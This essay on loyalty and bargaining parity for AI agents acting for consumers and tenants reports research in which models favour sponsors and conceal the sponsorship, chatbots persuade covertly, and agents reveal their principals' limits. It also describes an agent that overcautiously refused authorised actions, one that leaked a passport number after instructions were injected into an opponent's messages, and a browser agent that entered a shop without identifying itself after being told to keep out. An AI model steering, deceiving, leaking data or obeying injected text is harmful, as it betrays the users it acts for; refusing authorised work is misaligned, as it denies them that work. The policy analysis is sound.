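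Schwartz suggests that AI could look for objective defects in uncontested cases like these, such as missing evidence, calculations that don't agree, or required findings that the record doesn't support. It could also flag questions for the judge's discretion and set out the evidence for approval and for caution. The judge would still make every decision. Schwartz would like courts to have purpose-built software, and possibly to disclose when they use it. The same approach could help with settlements for children, or with the accounts of people who manage an incapacitated adult's money.

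This is a sensible proposal, partly because a false alarm takes up little of the judge's time. It would work well on package A if the lawyers' papers listed the $600 gain and the $900 loss separately. If the papers gave only an average gain of $300 per household, the calculations would all agree and the software might find nothing wrong. A guardian ad litem could go to the building and talk to the monthly tenants, but software that reads only the lawyers' filings can't, so a judge shouldn't be much reassured when it flags no problems.

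## Conflicts between a person and the company that supplies the agent

Giving the monthly tenants their own agent would help them only if it acted in their interest. The platform that supplies the tenants' agents gets a fee from the landlord for each renewal, say $150. One household could rent a similar flat two streets away for $1,200 a year less. Moving would cost $700, so the household would be $500 better off after a year if it left, but the platform earns its fee only if the household stays.

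The platform also earns the same $150 whether the agent gets the rent increase down to 5% or to 3%, so it has little reason to pay for a second night of bargaining. This can hurt tenants even if nobody at the company is dishonest. If the company tries several versions of its agent and keeps the one that brings in the most money, it will probably end up with one that settles quickly and seldom mentions other buildings.

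### How a provider can gain at the user's expense

One conflict is self-preferencing, in which a company's agent favours the company's own products. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping recommends and buys products for customers, and Amazon also sells its own brands. Amazon, which has blocked Meta's rival agent Muse, says Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). Le Recul, a small French review site, tested the French version and found that it promised the best price but compared prices only within Amazon (*Alexa pour vos Achats promet le meilleur prix*, 2026).

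That search is narrow, but a narrow search doesn't necessarily favour Amazon's own brands. The evidence for favouritism comes from Amazon's older recommendation systems. A 2021 audit described in *Agentic AI* (2026) found that they put Amazon's own brands ahead of comparable products from other sellers. AI models may also favour the companies that made them. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products. The models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified. This small bias could come from the training data without anyone at the company wanting it.

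Payments from sellers create another conflict. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. Users have to take that promise on trust, and ad revenue now gives the company a reason to break it that did not exist in 2025.

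The user's data can be worth money too. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that Alexa for Shopping draws on a customer's shopping history, preferences and audio recordings. Alexa for Shopping also took over the functions of an earlier Amazon agent that bought products from other shops while the customer stayed in the Amazon app. Amazon can therefore learn what its customers buy from competitors, which would help it set prices or choose its next own-brand product.

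Finally, the provider may also serve the businesses that sell to the user. Amazon advises shoppers and sells advertising to sellers. In August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued it for allegedly misleading advertisers about ad prices. Amazon (2026) called the suit misguided and said its ads had become more effective, with conversion rates up 24% between 2021 and 2025. A conversion is usually a purchase, so advertisers are paying to influence the same decisions that the shopping agent helps customers make.

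The tenants' platform could have all of these conflicts at once. It might recommend its own contents insurance, collect the landlord's fee, sell the landlord a list of households too busy to move, and depend on the landlord for next year's contract.

### Do chatbots steer people towards sponsors?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The operator's instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring airlines that paid a commission. The assistant had to recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost little more than half as much.

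Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about half and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. They rarely lied about the facts, but they often left out the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models that recommended the flight least often, failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of cases. Newer models have replaced these and may behave better or worse.

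*Just Ask for a Table* reports a similar test on twelve models, with similar results, and finds that a short request from the user sharply reduced sponsored recommendations. Such a request helps people who suspect a problem and are still choosing, but it does much less for someone who has told an agent to book a flight and report back afterwards.

No real travellers took part in those tests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 2,012 people who each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot.

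| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

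The accuracy figure includes anyone who noticed no bias as a zero. Moving sponsored books to the top of the list made little difference to the share of people who chose one, while active persuasion nearly tripled it. The labels and the warning lowered that share by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. When the researchers offered them $1 instead of their book, 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. But the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. A real seller may be paying for promotion because its product is overpriced. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced persuasion. Some people evidently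 minded being steered or trusted the recommendation less.

An agent can also influence someone's decision by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers, so it can't show how much real people would be affected. In the tenants' building, an agent could secure plenty of renewals without saying anything false if it asked all households how much more they could pay to stay, but never whether they would consider moving.

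### What a fiduciary may not do

If the platform were the households' fiduciary, its secret $150 fee would be a breach even if it had no effect on the rent. The details vary between countries and between types of fiduciary, but the traditional rules are strict:

- A fiduciary must avoid situations in which their own interests could conflict with their duty to the principal.
- A fiduciary may not keep a profit made from the position without the principal's consent.
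- Consent counts only if the fiduciary has disclosed everything that would matter to the decision.
- The principal does not have to prove a loss.

A dispute over the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel illustrates the last rule. Cedar Capital, a consultancy, negotiated the purchase of the hotel for a group of investors, who paid €211.5 million. The seller had agreed to pay Cedar €10 million, and Cedar had not properly told the investors about this payment. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the €10 million belonged to the investors. They did not have to show that they could have bought the hotel for less.

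The rule covers information as well as commissions. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor who acted for a family trust used what he had learned in that role to help take over a company in which the trust owned shares. He acted honestly, and the trust made money too. The House of Lords still ruled, by three votes to two, that he must give up his profit, though it allowed him generous payment for his work.

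The rule was harsh on the solicitor, but it exists because a principal can hardly ever prove what an adviser would have done without the conflict. The hotel investors couldn't rerun the negotiation with a loyal agent and compare the prices. With software, someone could delete the instruction about sponsors and run the same request again, which should make harm easier to prove. But the company usually has the only copy of the instructions and the records, so the reason for the rule still applies to most users.

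Informed consent makes the rules less rigid. A household that read "your landlord pays us $150 if you renew and nothing if you leave", understood it and agreed would have no complaint about the fee itself, though it could still object if the agent lied about the rent next door. Erickson suggests that the agent could instead decline to advise when a conflict is bad enough, and explain why. For milder conflicts, a reminder might be enough, such as a note about who owns Grok when a user asks it about Elon Musk.

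### The argument for a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues want the companies that develop and deploy AI agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An AI agent exercises discretion over its user's affairs.
2. The user can't see most of the choices it makes.
3. Disclosing a conflict doesn't protect the user enough.
4. The contract between user and company doesn't fill the gap.
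5. So the law should require the company to put the user's interests first within the delegated task.

The first premise is a matter of degree, because narrow instructions leave an agent little discretion and some agents still stop for approval before every step. The duty matters more as people let agents run for longer without checking on them.

The second premise seems right for most users. Someone whose agent books a hotel doesn't see the hotels the agent passed over. According to Le Recul, Reuters has published an internal Amazon document acknowledging that many answers from Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, were wrong or incomplete and that customers lacked the expertise to notice. These errors weren't necessarily signs of bias, but customers who can't spot a wrong answer probably won't spot a biased one. Good records could weaken the premise. Few people would read their agent's log,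 but they might have another company's agent check it.

The best evidence on disclosure is the book experiment, in which labels made little difference. But it was a single experiment about a free e-book, and people may pay more attention to a warning about their rent. *Designing Loyalty* argues more generally that disclosure works only for people who have time, skill and an alternative. A household that learned about the $150 would know not to trust its agent, but because the landlord chose the platform, its only alternative might be to bargain alone against the pricing agent.

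Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the duty would do more good than harm. A duty that nobody could enforce might be worse than none, because people would trust their agents more without better reason to.

### Could a contract do the job?

The fourth premise is currently true of the best-known products. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), a project commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty, and all of them used accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability to leave users with most of the risk of relying on the product. More expensive subscriptions generally allowed more use of the product without changing these terms.

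Greenwood thinks companies could promise loyalty to their users, whether or not the law would call the companies agents. A company would agree to specific behaviour that someone could check, such as never letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation without telling the user. A separate file would list the user's spending limits and approved sellers. The company could make these commitments even if its agent ran on a model from OpenAI or Google whose terms didn't include them.

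Attorney-client privilege keeps conversations between lawyers and their clients confidential, and since *United States v. Kovel* (1961) American courts have sometimes extended it to outsiders who act as the lawyer's agents. Companies that sell software to law firms therefore often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent. Consumers can't count on the same protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal court in New York found no privilege for material that a criminal defendant had produced with Claude on his own initiative.

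Greenwood concludes that companies choose to offer consumers weak terms, and the market for legal software supports this conclusion. But law firms pay for their software and can refuse to buy it without these promises. The tenants' platform is paid for by the landlord, who has no reason to ask for loyalty to the tenants.

Greenwood also tested whether a model would keep such promises. GPT-4o mini, a small and by now old model, received a contract listing its duties and passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. Only two of the 40 tested whether it could resist a conflict of interest. It passed both, but two scenarios are weak evidence of loyalty. In most of the failures that Greenwood discusses, the model was too cautious and refused to do something the user had authorised.

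A perfect score would also leave the main problem unsolved. The model in Greenwood's test had instructions to be loyal, while the models in the flight experiment had instructions that favoured sponsors. Both results suggest that a model's loyalty depends heavily on the company's instructions, which users normally can't read.

Contracts also tend to offer a weaker remedy. A court usually awards damages for what the customer lost, so a household that proved a breach but no loss might recover almost nothing, while a fiduciary would have to hand over the $150. A provider could close this gap by promising in its terms to pay users any commission it receives on their deals. That would cost an honest provider nothing, so users could reasonably be suspicious of one that refused.

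### What the Stanford brief proposes

Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that courts probably won't create the duty on their own. Even the company behind the software probably isn't the user's legal agent, because agency requires the principal to control the agent. They conclude that Congress or a regulator would have to act, using agency law as a model.

The tenth-floor couple's lack of control made it seem wrong to treat the software as their tool, and it also makes it harder to call the company their agent. They might answer that the law requires only a right to give instructions, and that trustees are fiduciaries even though beneficiaries don't direct them at all. A fiduciary duty often depends on whether someone undertook to act for another person and to put that person first.

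A British case about car loans suggests that courts will not readily find such an undertaking. Dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders, often without properly telling the customers. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries, since they were plainly selling cars for their own profit. One buyer still won under a consumer-credit law, partly because the commission made up 55% of the cost of his loan. A platform that advertises "your own agent, on your side" promises more than a car dealer does, so it might lose a similar case. But the tenants would take a considerable risk by suing.

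The brief would give developers and deployers at least four obligations:

1. **Disclosure.** They would tell users about referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. **No harmful steering.** They would make sure that the agent doesn't push their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the user's interests.
3. **Limits on data.** They would use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else.
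4. **Consent to serious actions.** They would get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, or actions in sensitive areas such as finance.

The first obligation would require the platform to tell households about the $150, and the fourth could have saved the couple's heating claim if giving up a legal claim counted as high-stakes. The second is milder than traditional fiduciary law because it would allow the agent to recommend a partner's hotel that was as good and as cheap as the others, and the company could apparently keep its disclosed commission. The third is as strict as traditional law. An operator that collected business intelligence from its users' purchases would breach the duty even if no user lost money, much like the solicitor in *Boardman*.

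The duty would apply only when an agent acts for a user with delegated authority, and only to that task. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from the 1974 US law on employee pensions, which makes companies fiduciaries only "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. They would apply the duty first in healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties, so tenants might not be covered until later.

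They also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since each user loses little and seldom finds out. They would therefore require companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and major departures from a user's instructions. Agents would carry digital credentials showing which company is behind them and the limits of their authority. If the tenants' agents had such credentials, the landlord could see before signing that the couple's agent had no authority to give up a claim.

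### Shareholders, tools and other objections

The law professor Jack Balkin made an earlier version of this proposal in 2016. He called companies that collect large amounts of personal data and invite people's trust "information fiduciaries", and argued that they should owe users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a map service, which shouldn't call a route the best just because it passes a pancake restaurant that paid $20. The duties Balkin proposed were fairly mild, since companies could still make money from advertising as long as they didn't betray the trust they had invited.

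Erickson bases the duty of loyalty on design, because an agent that talks like a trusted adviser encourages people to treat it as one. Genasci Smith and colleagues base it on the user's delegation of a task. Delegation seems the best basis for AI agents, because the duty matters more for an agent that can sign a lease than for a chatbot that can only discuss one, even if the chatbot is more charming.

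Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea in a 2019 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Company directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company makes its money by tracking users and selling their attention, loyalty to users would mean giving up much of that income, so its managers would owe conflicting duties to users and shareholders. The comparison with doctors is misleading because doctors don't normally earn their living from advertisers who want to influence their patients. Khan and Pozen also worried that talk of loyalty would make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

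Andrew Tuch replied that corporate law doesn't create this dilemma. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so they would have to obey a statute requiring loyalty to users, just as they obey laws on pollution or wages. Investment firms have shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to their clients. *Designing Loyalty* makes a similar point about healthcare and finance.

Tuch seems right about the law. Khan and Pozen are more convincing about incentives, because a company whose income depends on steering users will look for ways to steer them that the rules don't quite cover. The tenants' platform gets its whole income from the landlord's renewal fees, so training its staff better can't make it loyal. It would have to find other income, probably by charging the households. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expects loyalty duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat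 fees. Some households would rather have an agent that is free but has a conflict of interest than pay for a loyal one, and some couldn't afford to pay, so a strict duty might leave them with no agent.

Another objection is that an AI agent is only a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson answers that ordinary tools don't advise people across every part of their lives, and that the duty would in any case fall on the companies. The difference is even clearer when software acts for people, since it may choose what they buy while its maker collects a fee from the seller. The objection is stronger for free software that someone runs on their own computer, because if no company controls the agent or profits from its choices, there may be nobody who ought to owe the duty.

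### The AI AGENT Act and the regulators

Congress has not adopted the proposal, but one bill would enact part of it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists it as S. 5051 and as pending in the commerce committee.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give people a right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, which the June text defines as those with more than 50 million US customers in a month. Amazon, for example, could not simply shut out Muse while letting its own agent in. The bill partly answers Khan and Pozen's worry about distraction because it combines loyalty with more competition. Goodman (2026), a law professor, hopes that truly independent agents could become a counterweight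 to the platforms.

In return, providers would register with the FTC and their agents would have to meet what Warner's office (2026) calls "fiduciary-like legal obligations". The June text bars an agent from acting in any way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". A custodial user agent is software, which can't benefit from a commission in the ordinary sense. The drafters presumably meant the provider as well, but they should say so. The clause also requires some detriment to the user, so it might not cover a secret commission that cost the user nothing. Another clause protects the user's reasonable expectations, and it would apply if the commission went against them.

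On data, the draft is stricter than the Stanford brief. It would bar a provider from selling what it learns from an agent's work or using it for advertising or profiling, even if the user agreed by contract or otherwise consented. Traditional fiduciary law lets a well-informed principal agree to a conflict of interest. The draft's approach makes sense for consumers who click "agree" without reading, but it would also stop someone who understood the bargain from choosing a cheaper agent that showed ads based on their purchases.

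The FTC would enforce the duties and count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Agents would have to keep records and show them to users on request. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The bill also wouldn't cover the tenants' agents when they talk to the landlord, since a landlord with 200 flats isn't a large online platform.

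A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care differs from a duty of loyalty because an agent could search every flat in the city competently and still recommend the one whose owner pays the highest commission. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could prevent states from creating a duty of loyalty themselves.

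The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its guidelines require endorsers to disclose payments that would affect their credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that its 2024 AI cases were about false advertising, such as exaggerated claims for an "AI lawyer", and that it is unclear how the agency would treat an agent that quietly favours its maker. The FTC's August suit against Amazon concerns what the company told advertisers about ad prices, not how Alexa for Shopping treats customers.

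In September, senators asked the FTC to investigate Amazon's and Walmart's shopping chatbots (TechSpot, *Senators urge FTC to investigate whether Amazon and Walmart chatbots obscure*, 2026). A July report from Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy had found that the chatbots largely avoided questions about which products were made in the USA, or said they couldn't get the data (Scripps News, *Report shows Amazon, Walmart shopping bots avoid data on products*, 2026). The chatbots may simply have lacked reliable data, and an investigator could find out by examining the companies' instructions to them.

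The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, already prohibits some self-preferencing. The largest platforms may not rank their own products above competitors' on unfair terms. That could help a shopper whose agent belongs to one of those platforms, but the Act covers only companies that the European Commission has designated, and it creates no general duty of loyalty to users. *Agentic AI* questions whether auditors will get enough access to the underlying systems to tell if companies are complying.

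## When one side has the better agent

Even a loyal agent could get the tenants a bad deal. Say one household would pay up to 7% more rent to stay, and the landlord would accept an increase as small as 2%. One loyal agent might settle at 3% and another at 6%, though neither took a commission, leaked a secret or exceeded the household's limit. On a rent of $1,500 a month, the difference is $540 a year.

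Parity, unlike loyalty, concerns how an agent's ability compares with that of the agent on the other side. A household can object if its agent takes a secret commission, but an agent that loses to a better negotiator has usually done nothing wrong. The Restatement requires the care and competence that agents in similar circumstances normally show, and a cheap agent that performs like other cheap agents might well meet that standard.

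### A market with two grades of agent

The best evidence on parity comes from Project Deal, a market that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025 and reported on in April 2026. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office volunteered, and each got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in the office chat system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

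Anthropic ran three more copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Because the models were assigned at random, who got Opus didn't depend on the quality of their belongings or instructions.

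| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | No |

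The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so having the stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the average price to a buyer or a seller. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus also asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, let several buyers bid it up, and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby and sold it for $35.

The people with the weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked what they had bought and sold in each of the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a real preference.

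It may not be surprising that someone who likes her new lamp doesn't feel cheated over $2. People would presumably care more about $540 in rent if they knew about it. But Anthropic's participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, whereas a tenant sees only one deal and can't know what a better agent would have got.

Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and aggressive buyers paid no less. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that how people prompt their agents affects the results. If they are right, tenants who are bad at writing instructions have a further disadvantage.

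Project Deal was a pilot in which volunteers from one AI company traded cheap things with colleagues. Newer models have replaced both models it compared. The price estimates also rely on completed deals, so they may overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding promising trades. The direction of the result is believable, but we can learn little from its size about rents, where the other side is a business with much more to gain.

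### Losing by saying too much

An agent can also lose by overstepping what its principal allows. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests for this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. The other side follows a fixed script, so every model faces the same opponent. The agent's simulated principal sets a limit, can require the agent to ask before accepting some offers, and sometimes tightens the limit partway through. An agent succeeds if it gets an acceptable deal, or walks away when there is none, without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing anything confidential.

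Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. Of the agreements they reached, 48% involved at least one breach of duty. The agents mostly respected their principals' limits but often told the other side what the limits were. In one negotiation, an internet provider had offered a customer a credit of $140. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would file a complaint if she couldn't get at least $145, and she got $145.

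For comparison, Liu wrote a simple program that shares useful evidence, keeps secrets and asks for permission when it should. It succeeded 92% of the time and captured 70% of the possible gain above the principal's limit. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the gain fell to zero. The most successful AI model captured 32%, though Liu wrote the program knowing how the scenarios worked.

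The zero is a worst case, because the script always offers exactly the disclosed limit and then refuses to move. Liu notes that current AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they know. The test also left out the leading commercial models and never matched a stronger agent against a weaker one. Still, it suggests that a lot of bargaining ability is keeping your limit secret. A household whose limit leaked couldn't tell whether the platform had sold it or the agent had revealed it.

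The scripted opponent's fake deadlines and invented legal caps made hardly any difference, but instructions hidden in its messages raised the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points. One model, Gemma-4-12B, handed over a customer's passport number and home address in response to a bogus "automated compliance check". A landlord's agent that could extract private information this way wouldn't need to be the better negotiator. Liu gave one model a checklist of its duties, but its success rate didn't change significantly.

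### A personal AI for everyone

Some people hope that giving everyone a personal AI would prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy and government. Organisations usually beat individuals because they have more time, information and expertise. If everyone had a loyal AI representative as capable as the organisations' own, that advantage would disappear. People's representatives could also work together. People would then keep their influence even if AI agents did most of the bargaining.

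*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the representatives would be loyal but still finds the argument for them too optimistic. Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and whoever paid for more computing power would have better ones. Even if every citizen were guaranteed some minimum, a cheap personal model would probably lose to a company's best model running at full power.

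The tenants' building shows why the spending would be unequal. If the average rent is $1,500 a month, each percentage point of a rent increase costs the average household $180 a year and brings the landlord $36,000 from all 200 households. The landlord could sensibly spend $20,000 on an agent that gained one extra point. No household would spend more than $180 to stop it, although together the households have as much at stake as the landlord.

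But extra computing power may stop helping at some point. A household that would be $500 better off in a flat two streets away can refuse a bad offer, however clever the landlord's agent is. Once the household's own agent is good enough to find that flat and hide the most the household would pay, the landlord may gain little from a better agent. The post acknowledges that nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability affect the deals that agents reach. Project Deal compared only two models, so it can't show whether the advantage of having the better agent shrinks as both sides' agents improve.

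The post also argues that organisations have more to gain from AI than individuals do. Both now rely on human brains, which are good at being one person. But a company has to spread its thinking over many people, who lose information and wait for one another. AI could remove those problems, which an individual never had.

The landlord's pricing agent is a small example. A building manager with 200 renewals and a few spare hours can't argue with everyone, so a tenant who pushes back may keep the old rent because the manager has other things to do. The agent has time to argue with all 200 households, so tenants lose the protection that the manager's limited time gave them.

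Zach Shefska, the CEO of CarEdge, told Kern that a car dealership negotiates every day, while most people buy a car only occasionally. An agent can narrow that gap by collecting written quotes and comparing fees. Shefska sells such a service, but the point is fair. Many tenants never haggle, so even a mediocre agent could help them a lot, though it is unclear whether they would gain more than the landlord.

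Personal agents also have a harder time coordinating, because they answer to people who want different things, like the long-term and monthly tenants, while a company can design its agents to share information and work towards the same goal. One commenter replied that AI representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators do when the people they represent share some values. The tenants' agents pooled 150 households' answers in one night, which would be hard to do by knocking on doors. But in the tests by Paliskara and colleagues, separate agents often coordinated badly unless someone gave them a good procedure, and the landlord doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

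Another commenter pointed out that personal AI could also make people less equal. Richer people would gain an advantage by buying faster and smarter agents, and less cautious people would gain one by letting their agents act with less supervision. If two families want the same flat, for example, one may get it because its agent can sign the lease at two in the morning, before the other family has read it.

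The best reply to the post came from the same commenter, who proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI tailored to that person's values. The AIs would debate under fixed rules in something like a parliament with one member per citizen. Nobody could buy a better representative, but only if the government banned private ones. The post reaches a similar, more general conclusion that personal AI is useful at the margin, but that people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

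Having the government supply people with agents is a more convincing plan than relying on personal AI alone, but it requires a lot of trust in the government. A family appealing against the city's decision on its housing benefit would depend on an agent the authorities supplied. The US has long had a version of this problem, because the governments that prosecute defendants also pay their public defenders.

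### Lawyers for people who can't afford one

In 1961, Clarence Gideon stood trial in Florida for breaking into a pool hall. He asked for a lawyer, but the judge refused, so he defended himself and got five years in prison. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer for anyone who faces a serious criminal charge and can't afford one. Governments spend heavily on prosecutors, and defendants with money hire the best lawyers they can get. The justices took both facts as signs that lawyers are necessities. Gideon had a lawyer at his second trial, and the jury acquitted him.

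The Court has been much less generous outside criminal cases. Abby Gail Lassiter lost her parental rights over her son at a hearing where the county had a lawyer and she didn't. In *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981), the Court ruled 5–4 that this did not violate her rights. It said judges should presume a right to a free lawyer only if the person could lose their physical liberty. Otherwise, they should weigh what the person stands to lose, the government's interests and the risk of a wrong decision.

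Even a person facing jail doesn't always have a right to a lawyer. Michael Turner spent a year in jail in South Carolina for failing to pay child support, after a short hearing at which neither he nor the child's mother had a lawyer. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the state did not automatically have to provide him with one, partly because an "asymmetry of representation" between the parents could make the hearing less fair. But the state should have told him that the case depended on whether he could pay, given him a form to set out his finances, let him respond to questions about them, and made a finding on whether he could pay. Because it did none of this, the Court ruled in his favor. It did not decide what a state must do when the government itself is collecting the money, usually with its own lawyer.

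People who have a right to a lawyer are entitled to a competent one, but not to one as good as the prosecutor. Under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), defendants who claim their lawyer was inadequate must show both that the lawyer's work fell below a reasonable professional standard and that there is a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result.

Another approach is to restrict the stronger side. In California's small claims courts, lawyers generally can't represent anyone at the hearing, and a company can claim only half as much as an individual. A federal rule lets people cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers within three business days, which gives them time to reconsider after a persuasive sales pitch. Under the Model Rules, if someone without a lawyer has interests that conflict with a client's, the client's lawyer may not give that person any legal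 advice except to find a lawyer.

### What might work for AI agents

A tenant negotiating a renewal isn't facing jail, so these cases wouldn't give her a right to a lawyer, let alone to an AI agent. But legislatures can go further than the Constitution requires. In 2017, for example, New York City decided to provide lawyers for low-income tenants facing eviction.

A public AI agent would be the nearest equivalent to Gideon's lawyer. Cost is a major reason governments don't provide more lawyers, and another copy of an agent is far cheaper than another lawyer. Without having to bargain, the public agent could read the platform's 5% deal and tell the couple on the tenth floor that they were about to lose their heating claim. It should come from a body independent of the housing department, for the same reason that public defenders don't work for prosecutors. *Turner* also suggests offering it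 to both sides. Otherwise, a retired man who lets out one flat might face a tenant with a much better negotiator than his own.

A minimum quality standard would resemble *Strickland*, except that a regulator could test an agent before anyone relied on it. Liu's test would be a reasonable start, because an agent that tells the landlord its client's limit in 80% of negotiations, as the worst model did, shouldn't be on the market. But a fixed standard wouldn't guarantee parity, which also depends on the other side's agent. An agent that passed in January could be badly outmatched by June if the landlord had upgraded. To maintain parity, the regulator would have to keep testing tenants' agents against the kind of agents landlords actually use.

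Disclosing the model has some appeal, since the participants in Project Deal couldn't tell from their deals which model they had, but it would help tenants more to learn that households in similar flats had renewed at 3%. Most tenants wouldn't know what to make of a model's name, and the name doesn't show how much computing power the landlord has paid for. A single percentage is easy to compare, unlike a bundle of second-hand goods. Competing landlords could use the same figures to keep rents up, though, so it may be better to show them only to tenants in the building.

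Simpler procedures look more promising than any of these because they make bargaining ability matter less. A rule could require the landlord to offer every household the same increase and keep the offer open for a week. That would protect weak negotiators, but it would also rule out some good deals, such as a lower rent for a household willing to sign for three years. A narrower rule, with very little downside, could require a separate screen, like the form Turner should have received, where each household chooses whether to give up its repair claims. The couple wouldn't need a talented agent to make that choice.

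### Can a business refuse to deal with someone's agent?

Businesses can generally choose whom they deal with, but the law sometimes makes them accept a representative. US employers must bargain with a union that represents their workers. A debt collector who knows that a debtor has a lawyer must normally contact the lawyer instead of the debtor. Many states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, under which a bank may check a customer's power of attorney but can't refuse a valid one without a good reason. For example, the bank may refuse if it could have refused the same transaction with the customer in person.

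Those laws concern human representatives. The most important dispute over AI agents so far is between Amazon and Perplexity. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser in 2025, Amazon told it to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Comet's assistant entered anyway, without sending a signal that would have identified it as an AI agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued that November under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In March 2026, a judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected there, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

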